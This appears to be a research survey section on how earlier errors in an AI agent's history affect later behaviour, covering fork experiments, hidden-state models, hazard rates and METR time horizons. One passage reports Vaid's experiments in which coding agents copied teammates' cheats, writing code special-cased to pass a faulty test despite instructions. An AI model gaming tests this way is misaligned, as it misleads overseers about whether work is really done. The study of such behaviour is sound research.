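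A *neutral edit* changes the history without adding or removing an error, which helps measure the effect of editing itself. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a note that contained no useful information but matched the length of an informative one. On one benchmark, the note changed the results by 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 2.3. On another, it raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 6.7 points. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a neutral edit has no effect.

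Xiao and colleagues found a similarly surprising result in one set of tasks. Taking a fresh look let the agent succeed in ten runs that would otherwise have failed. When the agent took the same look but the software hid what it saw, eight of those ten still succeeded. Without this control, the researchers would probably have attributed all ten successes to the new information.

### Errors in a running total

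Sinha and colleagues used edited histories to separate the effect of earlier errors from that of a long context. They gave each model a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and reply with the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Accuracy fell as the conversation continued. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven small and medium-sized models in the first test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

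Later turns have a longer context and more mistakes before them. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's replies with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong from none to all, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every history had the same number of turns, so any difference in accuracy between them came from the errors.

After an error-free history, the drop in accuracy by turn 100 was due to length alone. The drop grew as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models lost less accuracy with length, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose.

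The scoring rule matters here because one wrong total makes all the later totals wrong. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An injected error therefore didn't automatically count against the next turn. However, the rule as they define it would penalise a model that noticed the mistake and restored the true total. Anyone repeating the experiment should record such corrections separately.

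When the researchers showed a model only the most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. This supports the idea that old errors in the context reduce accuracy, but this fix works only for tasks like this one, where the model needs nothing from the conversation except the last total. Asking models to check their earlier answers worked less well. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy later collapsed.

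### Reasoning models

The Qwen3 models that reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the pattern in the context. Or they may have worked out each answer from scratch, since the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history and their new reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers.

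This protection doesn't extend to every task. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems, either alone or with an incorrect solution written by another model or by an earlier run of the same one. They told the models to check the solution before writing their own. The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems:

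| Model | Correct without a draft | Correct after one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

Qwen3-32B lost 16 points, although Qwen3 reasoning models were unaffected by errors in the running total. A wrong draft is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve, and it contains reasoning the model can follow, whereas the model can ignore an old total by adding up the numbers again.

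The small drops for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are uncertain. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question, but the fork points are the problems, and the four sets contain only 60 in all. The larger drops are much harder to attribute to chance, and similar drops appeared in tests of science, code and arithmetic puzzles. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

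### Would the model have produced this history?

The main objection to these experiments is that an edited history may be unlike anything the model would produce. A model that errs on 2% of turns will practically never have 50 errors in its last 100 replies. If an evaluator inserts that many, the model may respond to how strange the history is, for instance by continuing as though wrong answers were expected. The evaluator would then learn little about the model's ordinary mistakes.

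One way to get histories that the model really produces is to use its own errors. At each fork point, the evaluator samples many replies from the model, then picks one correct reply and one wrong reply at random. This works only where the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and errors can take many samples to find (50 on average if the error rate is 2%). The wrong replies may also be longer or less confident than the correct ones, so a realistic pair of histories is usually less closely matched than a pair that differs by a single edited word.

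Predetermined errors are better for comparing models than errors sampled from each model. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) altered correct tool calls in set ways, such as dropping a required argument, and gave every model the same faulty calls. Gumaan avoided sampling because larger models make rarer and harder mistakes, so a difference between models could have come from the mistakes rather than from how the models responded to them.

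Artificial errors can affect a model's later answers. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), the inserted mistakes were random wrong options from multiple-choice questions, including ones the models were unlikely to choose. Accuracy fell by 10–42% after one mistake and 24–62% after five. But artificial errors can understate the effect of real ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 48 of 84 coding agents copied a cheat written by another agent, compared with 11 of 84 when the experimenters wrote the cheat. An evaluator who had tested only the experimenters' cheat would have concluded that the agents were fairly resistant.

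The objection therefore means that results from edited histories may not apply to ordinary use, though it doesn't show that these histories exaggerate carry-over. Evaluators can check this by including realistic histories with only one or two errors. They can also compare the experimental effect with the corrected streak gap in unedited reruns of the same tasks. If one inserted error raises the error rate by 30 points but natural errors are followed by almost no increase, the inserted error is probably a poor substitute for a natural one.

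If an evaluator changes a reasoning model's answer but leaves the original reasoning in place, the history contradicts itself, and the model may respond to the contradiction. Sinha and colleagues met this problem when they asked Gemma3 models to reason step by step. They generated faulty reasoning to match the wrong answers, and accuracy still fell as errors in the history increased, but they left this test out of their main analysis because they considered the set-up too difficult to control.

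### Changing the text or the environment

An agent's error often leaves traces in both the transcript and the environment. To measure the error's full effect, the evaluator has to change both, comparing a history that contains the error and its consequences with one that doesn't. Changing only the transcript measures the effect of what the agent reads, but it can make the transcript misdescribe the environment.

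Xiao and colleagues changed only the text when they showed their agent an observation from two actions earlier. In a separate set of 75 tasks, the agent succeeded 81% of the time with correct observations, 60% with the outdated one and 72% when a message said that no observation was available. The environment was the same in all three cases, so a single misleading observation lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points, compared with 9 for a missing one.

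Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when a developer corrects an error in the transcript but not in the environment. They took 319 moments at which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had entered a wrong value. The wrong value stayed in the grid while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from four versions of the history. The researchers then checked the next two or three squares that still needed a correct value:

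| History | Squares filled correctly |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error | 50% |
| Original, plus a neutral note | 51% |
| Original, plus a note with the correct value | 66% |
| Edited to look as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The third and fourth histories both contained the correct value, but one helped and the other did harm. A model that reads that a square is already correct has little reason to return to it, but this can explain only part of the loss, because most of it occurred on other squares. The two histories also differed in several ways besides accuracy. For example, the note came from the user and implied that work remained.

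In a second experiment, the researchers changed the text and the environment independently. They stopped agents just after a write to a database in a set of simulated everyday apps. They then varied whether the write had taken effect and whether the transcript reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each combination on 65 tasks, with these success rates:

| Message in the transcript | Write took effect | Write did not take effect |
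|---|---|---|
| Success | 49% | 28% |
| Failure | 38% | 45% |

When the write was missing, a false report of success lowered the success rate by 17 points. When the write was in place, a false report of failure lowered it by 10 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 often wrote the same data again. An evaluator who tested only one of these cases would have concluded that success messages help or that they hurt, depending on the case. The wording of the messages may account for part of the result, since only the failure message explicitly said that no data had changed.

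These results suggest that deleting errors from the history may not always reduce later errors. If the mistake is still in the environment, the agent may need the record of it. Deletion can fail even when the mistake left the environment unchanged. Gumaan tested small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that deleting a failed tool call made them repeat the identical call 2.6 times as often as leaving it in, because deletion restored the context that had produced it. Seeing the failed call also made the models more likely to write it again than they had been before the first attempt. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong worked best.

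### Cheating that spreads between agents

The history can also show another agent's earlier behaviour. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agent sessions. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

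When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

Those two groups were not assigned at random. A cheat appeared in the record only if a teammate had already cheated on the same problem, and some problems may have made cheating easier or more tempting. Vaid's experiments with planted records avoid this difficulty because the experimenter decided what each agent saw. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

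GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time with no cheat in view, far more than the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and didn't see the sentence. Comparing 96% with 7% would therefore have overstated the effect of the teammate's cheat as nearly 90 percentage points, when it was about 52.

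Vaid also kept the cheat the same and changed only its label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

Two of the experiments address carry-over within one agent's episode. When the record listed an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with 84 of 84 when the record listed the same cheat as a teammate's. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. When agents continued to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most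 of the effect depended on continuing the same conversation.

The effect varied greatly between models and problems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code, cheating spread from one planted cheater to 30% of agents after four rounds on one problem. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The network experiment included more than 9,000 agent sessions but only two problems, so it gives little evidence of how often cheating would spread on other problems.

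### Does recovering from one error help with the next?

If bad behaviour in the history can lead to more of it, a successful recovery might make later recoveries more likely. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 1,259 recorded runs of agents that used websites and desktop software. The agents made 1,403 errors and corrected 725 of them without help, usually within two or three steps.

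The researchers then found 613 pairs in which an agent had recovered from one error before making another. Agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors when both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, but from 47.5% when the types differed. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery.

Differences between types of error could produce the same gap without any learning. Suppose there are two equally common types, and agents recover from 90% of one and 30% of the other, whatever happened earlier. Three quarters of the errors that an agent has recovered from are then of the easy type. A later error of the same type is also easy three quarters of the time, so the recovery rate is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%. A later error of the other type is easy only a quarter of the time, so the rate is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 30%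 = 45%. These figures are very close to the reported ones, although no recovery in the example affects another. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that types of error may differ in difficulty, but only to explain differences in the speed of recovery.

Every pair in the analysis also begins with a recovery, so there is no comparison with agents that never made the first error. The pairs aren't independent either, because a run with six errors of the same type, each corrected in turn, contributes 15 pairs. A few runs in which an agent kept making and fixing the same error could therefore account for much of the result.

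The evidence on speed has similar problems. For errors of the same type, 79.4% of later recoveries took no more steps than the earlier recovery. But most recoveries take only a few steps, so ties are common. If 40% of pairs tied and the rest were equally likely to go either way, the later recovery would be no slower in 70% of pairs. Later errors also leave less time before the run ends, so slow recoveries from them are more likely to go unrecorded.

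A fork experiment could test for learning directly. The evaluator would stop an agent just after it typed into the wrong field and prepare two histories. In one, the agent made and corrected the same mistake earlier in the run, and in the other it got that earlier step right. The current mistake and the state of the website would be identical in both. If agents recovered more often with the first history, the earlier recovery would have helped. Repeating the test with a different type of earlier mistake would show whether the benefit is specific to similar mistakes.

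## Feedback, hidden states and the risk of failure in long runs

A fork experiment can show that an earlier error makes another more likely. The harm over a long run also depends on how long that effect lasts, which differs sharply between two kinds of dependence. In *feedback*, an outcome itself makes the same outcome more likely next time, as when an agent copies a wrong file path from its last call. A *hidden state* is an unobserved condition that changes the error rate for several turns, such as an agent's misunderstanding of its goal, a model's drift into a different persona, or a faulty server.

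### Two models of the same gap

The simplest model of feedback is a *Markov chain* on the outcomes, in which the chance of an error depends only on whether the last turn was an error. In a *hidden Markov model*, the chain is on the agent's states instead. The agent is in either a normal or a bad state, which sets its error rate, and the errors themselves don't affect later turns.

Suppose an agent errs on 5% of turns in the normal state and 40% in the bad one. It spends 20% of its turns in the bad state and, once there, has a 90% chance of staying for the next turn. Its overall error rate is 12%. It errs on 26% of turns that follow an error and 10% of turns that follow a good turn, a gap of about 16 percentage points. A feedback model can have exactly the same two rates, so the one-turn gap cannot tell the models apart. Longer histories can:

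| Most recent outcomes | Next error rate with feedback | Next error rate with a hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| One error | 26% | 26% |
| Two errors in a row | 26% | 34% |
| Three errors in a row | 26% | 36% |
| An error, then a good turn | 10% | 21% |
| Two good turns in a row | 10% | 9% |

The fourth row offers the most practical test. With feedback, one good turn cancels the effect of the error before it, but an agent in a hidden bad state may get one turn right by luck and remain in that state. The evaluator can therefore take all the turns that follow a good turn and check whether the outcome before the good turn still helps predict the outcome after it.

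The link between errors also fades faster with feedback than with a hidden state. Two turns after an error, the error rate is higher than it is two turns after a good turn, by 3 percentage points with feedback and 14 with a hidden state. Five turns after an error, the difference is practically zero with feedback but still almost 10 points with a hidden state.

These comparisons rule out only the simplest form of feedback. If an agent reacts to its last five outcomes, its errors may look much like those from a hidden state. A mixture of easy and hard episodes will also look like a hidden state, because difficulty lasts for the whole episode. The evaluator still needs reruns of the same task, or shuffling within episodes, to tell mixed difficulty from a hidden state.

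Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, built a similar test into a method for forecasting agent reliability. They sort an agent's steps into types, such as planning or reading a tool's result, and estimate how often each type leads to each other type, to success or to failure. They then check whether the previous two steps predict the next one better than the last step alone. If so, a simple chain, in which each step depends only on the one before, is inadequate. On seven sets of controlled traces, the chain's forecasts of success within a given number of steps were all within about 5 points of the results on held-out traces. They leave the raw runs from two widely used agent benchmarks for future work, so it remains uncertain how often real agents fit such a simple model.

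### Why outcomes understate a hidden state

In the example, the error rates in the two states differ by 35 points, but the error rate after an error is only 16 points higher than after a good turn. The gap is smaller mainly because an error is an unreliable sign of the bad state. The normal state is far more common, so a third of the errors happen there. The probability that the agent was in the bad state is 67% after an error and 14% after a good turn. Multiplying this 53-point difference by the 35-point effect of the state gives a gap of 18.6 points. The state may also change before the next turn, which reduces the gap to 16.2.

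The general formula for the one-turn gap is

gap = *d*² × *w*(1 − *w*) × *λ* / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

Here *d* is the difference in error rate between the states, *w* is the share of turns in the bad state and *p* is the overall error rate. The persistence, *λ*, is the chance that an agent in the bad state will still be in it next turn, minus the chance that an agent in the normal state will move to it. In the example, *λ* is 0.90 − 0.025 = 0.875. Because *d* is squared, a bad state that raises the error rate only slightly is especially hard to detect. If the error rate in the bad state were 22.5% instead of 40%, *d* would halve, but the gap would fall by about two thirds, to 5.5 points.

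This loss would occur even with a perfect grader, and grading mistakes and streak selection bias would lower the measured gap further. An evaluator who finds a gap of 5 points therefore cannot conclude that the agent's reliability varies by only 5 points during a run.

### Edits that separate the two

Changing the history gives a more direct test. Suppose the evaluator replaces an agent's latest error with the correct action, in both the transcript and the environment, and reruns the next turn. The error rate falls from 26% to 10% in the feedback model but stays at 26% in the hidden-state model, because correcting the action does not end the bad state. Adding an error after a good history raises the error rate only in the feedback model.

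If correcting the error makes no difference, the evaluator can look for where the state is stored. A misunderstood goal may be in the plan the agent wrote at the start, in which case rewriting the plan should help. If a server is at fault, rerunning the unchanged history on another server should help.

Feedback and hidden states can also combine, when an error puts the agent into a lasting bad state. An evaluator can test for this by inserting an error followed by several good turns. If the error's effect came from simple feedback, the good turns would remove it. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem were more likely to cheat on a different problem later in the conversation, which looks more like a lasting state than copying.

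### Looking for states in real sessions

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, studied sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each answered reading questions in one continuous conversation and programming questions in another. They fitted hidden Markov models with one to four states to the first 70% of each session and measured how well these Markov models predicted the rest. A one-state model treats the outcomes as independent once the type of question is known.

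Three states were chosen for Claude's reading session, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. Each state had at least a 93% chance of lasting to the next question. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Claude sometimes entered a long period in which it got most questions wrong.

The predictions give little support for this. For Claude, using three states instead of one raised the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcomes, from −72.43 to −72.22. This means the three-state model gave the whole held-out sequence only about 1.2 times the probability that the one-state model did. The improvement was similarly small for GPT-5.2's programming session, and one state predicted best in the other two sessions. On simulated data with states that did last, three states improved the score by 21 points. The simulated test set was apparently about ten times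 larger, but a tenth of that improvement would still be about 2 points, compared with 0.2 for Claude.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also found that the three-state model gave a wider range of uncertainty for Claude's reliability than a model that treats outcomes as independent. They concluded that ignoring dependence can make evaluators overconfident. However, when they shuffled the order of Claude's outcomes and fitted the three-state model again, the range widened slightly, from 21.8 to 22.8 percentage points. Shuffling removes any real sequence of states, so most of the extra width must come from the model's flexibility. On simulated independent data, the three-state model's range was also wider, at almost six times the width of the simpler model's.

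An evaluator can avoid this mistake with a permutation test whose statistic is the improvement in log score over the one-state model. A model's internal activity might reveal states that are not visible in its outcomes, but the activity-based predictors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested could not identify early on which runs of the same task would fail.

### Completing many steps in a row

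Dependence also affects forecasts for long tasks. If every step has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of completing *N* steps without an error is 0.99^*N*. Wang and colleagues point out that this falls below one half at 69 steps. This calculation, common in discussions of agents, assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task.

Clustering makes a flawless run more likely if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose the agent still errs on 1% of steps, but half of its errors lead directly to another. The error rate after a good step is then only about 0.5%, and the chance of 69 steps without an error rises from 50% to 70%. If any error is fatal, an evaluator should forecast from the rate of first errors, because the average rate also includes errors made after the task had already failed.

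Survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as death or equipment failure, calls this rate the *hazard*. The hazard at a given step is the probability that the first failure comes there, among runs that have not yet failed. If 80 runs reach step 10 without failing and four of them fail there, the estimated hazard is 5%. A run that the evaluator cuts off at step 15 still counts in the estimates up to that step. The chance of getting through *N* steps is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

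*S*(*N*) = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*_*N*)

### When agents can recover

An agent can still complete many tasks after an error if it corrects the error in time. Wang and colleagues model this with three states. A *clean* run contains no error that matters. A *contaminated* run contains one, perhaps a false belief in the agent's notes, but can still succeed. A *failed* run cannot recover.

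In their example, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent never recovers from contamination, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, and only half of those are clean. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of becoming clean again at each step, about 60% have not failed, and nearly all of those are clean. The agent is equally likely to make its first mistake in both cases, but in the second, recovery is five times as likely as failure at each contaminated step, so five out of six contaminations end in recovery.

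Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on recovery. But preventing errors also has a large effect. With no recovery, halving the contamination rate from 3% to 1.5% would raise survival to 31%. Keeping the rate at 3% and giving the agent a 5% chance of recovery at each step would have the same effect. A developer could use such a comparison to decide whether to work on preventing mistakes or detecting them.

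The figures are illustrative, and real recovery rates are hard to measure. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. Something flagged a problem in 29 of them, but no response fully removed the underlying error. That sample contains only failures, though, and the agents that Duan and colleagues studied corrected about half of their errors.

Difficulty can distort these rates too. Wang and colleagues cite an agent based on GPT-4 whose attempts to edit code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The rate may have dropped because a failed edit confused the agent, or because the edits that failed were the hard ones.

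Some long runs seem to enter a state they rarely leave. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test, models manage a simulated vending business in runs of more than 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Each decision is simple, but the Vending-Bench paper reports that every model had runs that derailed, for instance because the model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. The breakdowns did not coincide with the model's context filling up, so running out of context does not explain them. In the three-state model, such a loop would be a contaminated state with almost no chance of recovery. To test this, an evaluator could correct the misread delivery date soon after the mistake in some copies of a run and much later in others.

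### Half-lives and METR's tasks

The best-known debate about hazards in AI agents uses data from METR, a research non-profit. METR gives agents software tasks and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, this is about four minutes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two. The model predicts that the 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.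 For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. He suggested that the pattern arises because long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause failure, and agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

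*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/*s*)^*k*]

The scale *s* sets how long the agent typically lasts, and the shape *k* sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

The shape matters greatly for work that needs high reliability. If an agent's 50% horizon is ten hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. With a *k* of 0.6, it would be about half a minute, because more of the risk comes at the start. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's. Ord therefore called 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

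### Why a falling hazard can mislead

METR's scores record whether a run succeeded, but not when a failed run went wrong. The hazard rate in this debate therefore comes from comparing success on short tasks with success on different, longer ones, and nobody observed agents becoming less likely to fail as a task progressed.

A mixture of tasks can produce a falling hazard even when it is constant within each task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half 10%:

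| Steps completed without failure | Share of surviving runs on hard tasks | Hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 13% | 2.2% |
| 30 | 5% | 1.5% |

No agent improves during any run. Runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so the remaining runs are increasingly on easy tasks. A developer who relaxed supervision after 30 steps would be making a mistake on the hard tasks, where the next step is still ten times as risky as on the easy ones. Ord (2025) warned in a footnote that averaging over tasks could have this effect, and noted that the human curve might also combine results from more and less able people.

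A hidden state can produce the same decline even when the tasks don't differ. In the example at the start of this section, the error rate is 12% on the first turn but falls towards 7% in runs that have had no errors, because a long clean record makes it more likely that the agent is in its normal state.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that METR's success curves reveal little about how the hazard changes within a task. If the tasks differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6 can arise from tasks whose own *k* is 0.6 or any higher number, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. The same is true of METR's log-logistic curves if they are not too steep. More tasks of the same kind would make the curve more precise but would not settle the question.

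Measuring time in human minutes causes another difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a task takes a person, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. An agent's hazard per human minute would therefore look low in that range, even though nothing about the agent had changed.

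### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice provides information that a single run cannot. Suppose a task has a constant hazard *z*, so the chance of success at length *t* is e^(−*zt*). The chance that two independent runs both succeed is e^(−2*zt*), which is also the chance that one run succeeds at twice the length. This holds for every *z*, so it survives averaging over easy and hard tasks, provided that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Zhao extended the argument to hazards that change:

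chance that two runs both succeed at length *t* = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*

The multiplier is 2 if the hazard is constant, more than 2 if it falls and less than 2 if it rises. Zhao's estimates for the median frontier model imply a multiplier of about 1.3 in the older release of METR's data and 1.4 in the newer one. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above 2 in any of the main analyses, so the repeated runs give no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks.

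The evidence that the risk of failure rises is weaker than the low multipliers suggest, because they are low as a result of an agent's runs on the same task tending to agree. Nguyen and Fithian observed that in 83% of cases the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected under independence. Because a temporary fault could also make runs agree if they took place together, Zhao compared runs from different batches. The intervals were entirely below 2 for all five frontier models in the older release, but for only three of the five that he could test in the newer one. When he used all pairs of runs, but only the tasks in the newer release whose lengths were based on timing people, none of the ten frontier models had an interval entirely below 2.

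Even a reliable multiplier below 2 would have two possible explanations. Errors might accumulate within a task and raise the hazard, or the difficulty of a task for an agent might grow faster than the time a person needs. To distinguish them, Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping at successive milestones, and repeating each version. Inserting errors into some runs would show how much of any increase in the hazard comes from earlier mistakes.

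### Error bars on average scores

Dependence matters even to an evaluator who wants only an average score. Turns from the same episode tend to resemble one another, so each additional turn adds less information than a turn from a new episode. If every pair of turns within an episode has a correlation of *ρ*, and each episode has *m* turns, then

effective number of turns = actual number / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

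With 100 episodes of 20 turns and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 2,000 turns carry as much information as about 690 independent ones. If the error rate is 20%, the correct 95% interval is about 3 percentage points on either side, compared with about 1.8 if the turns are treated as independent.

Adding more episodes helps much more than making each one longer. With 100 episodes of 200 turns, the evaluator has ten times as many turns to grade as with 100 episodes of 20, but the effective number is only about 960. With 100 episodes, it can never exceed 1,000, however long they are. Splitting the same 20,000 turns into 1,000 episodes of 20 raises the effective number to about 6,900.

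The formula assumes that distant turns are as strongly correlated as neighbouring ones, which is true if the correlation comes from differences between episodes. If the correlation fades with distance, the evaluator should use the average correlation over all pairs of turns in an episode. The two models at the start of this section have the same one-turn gap of 16 points, but 100 episodes of 20 turns are equivalent to about 1,470 independent turns for the model with feedback and only about 760 for the one with the hidden state. The one-turn gap is therefore not enough to calculate an error bar.

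The evaluator does not need to know the cause of the correlation to estimate the uncertainty in the overall score. If the episodes are independent and equally long, they can calculate each episode's average score, take the standard deviation of those averages and divide it by the square root of the number of episodes. If the lengths differ, they can resample whole episodes with replacement many times and measure how much the overall score varies.

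The episodes may also be related. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Evan Miller, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which showed that treating grouped benchmark questions as independent understates the uncertainty. The same applies to repeated runs of one task and to repeated continuations from one fork point. Zhao resampled whole families of similar tasks for this reason. The newer METR release has 228 tasks but only 79 families, so an interval that treated every run as independent would be too narrow.
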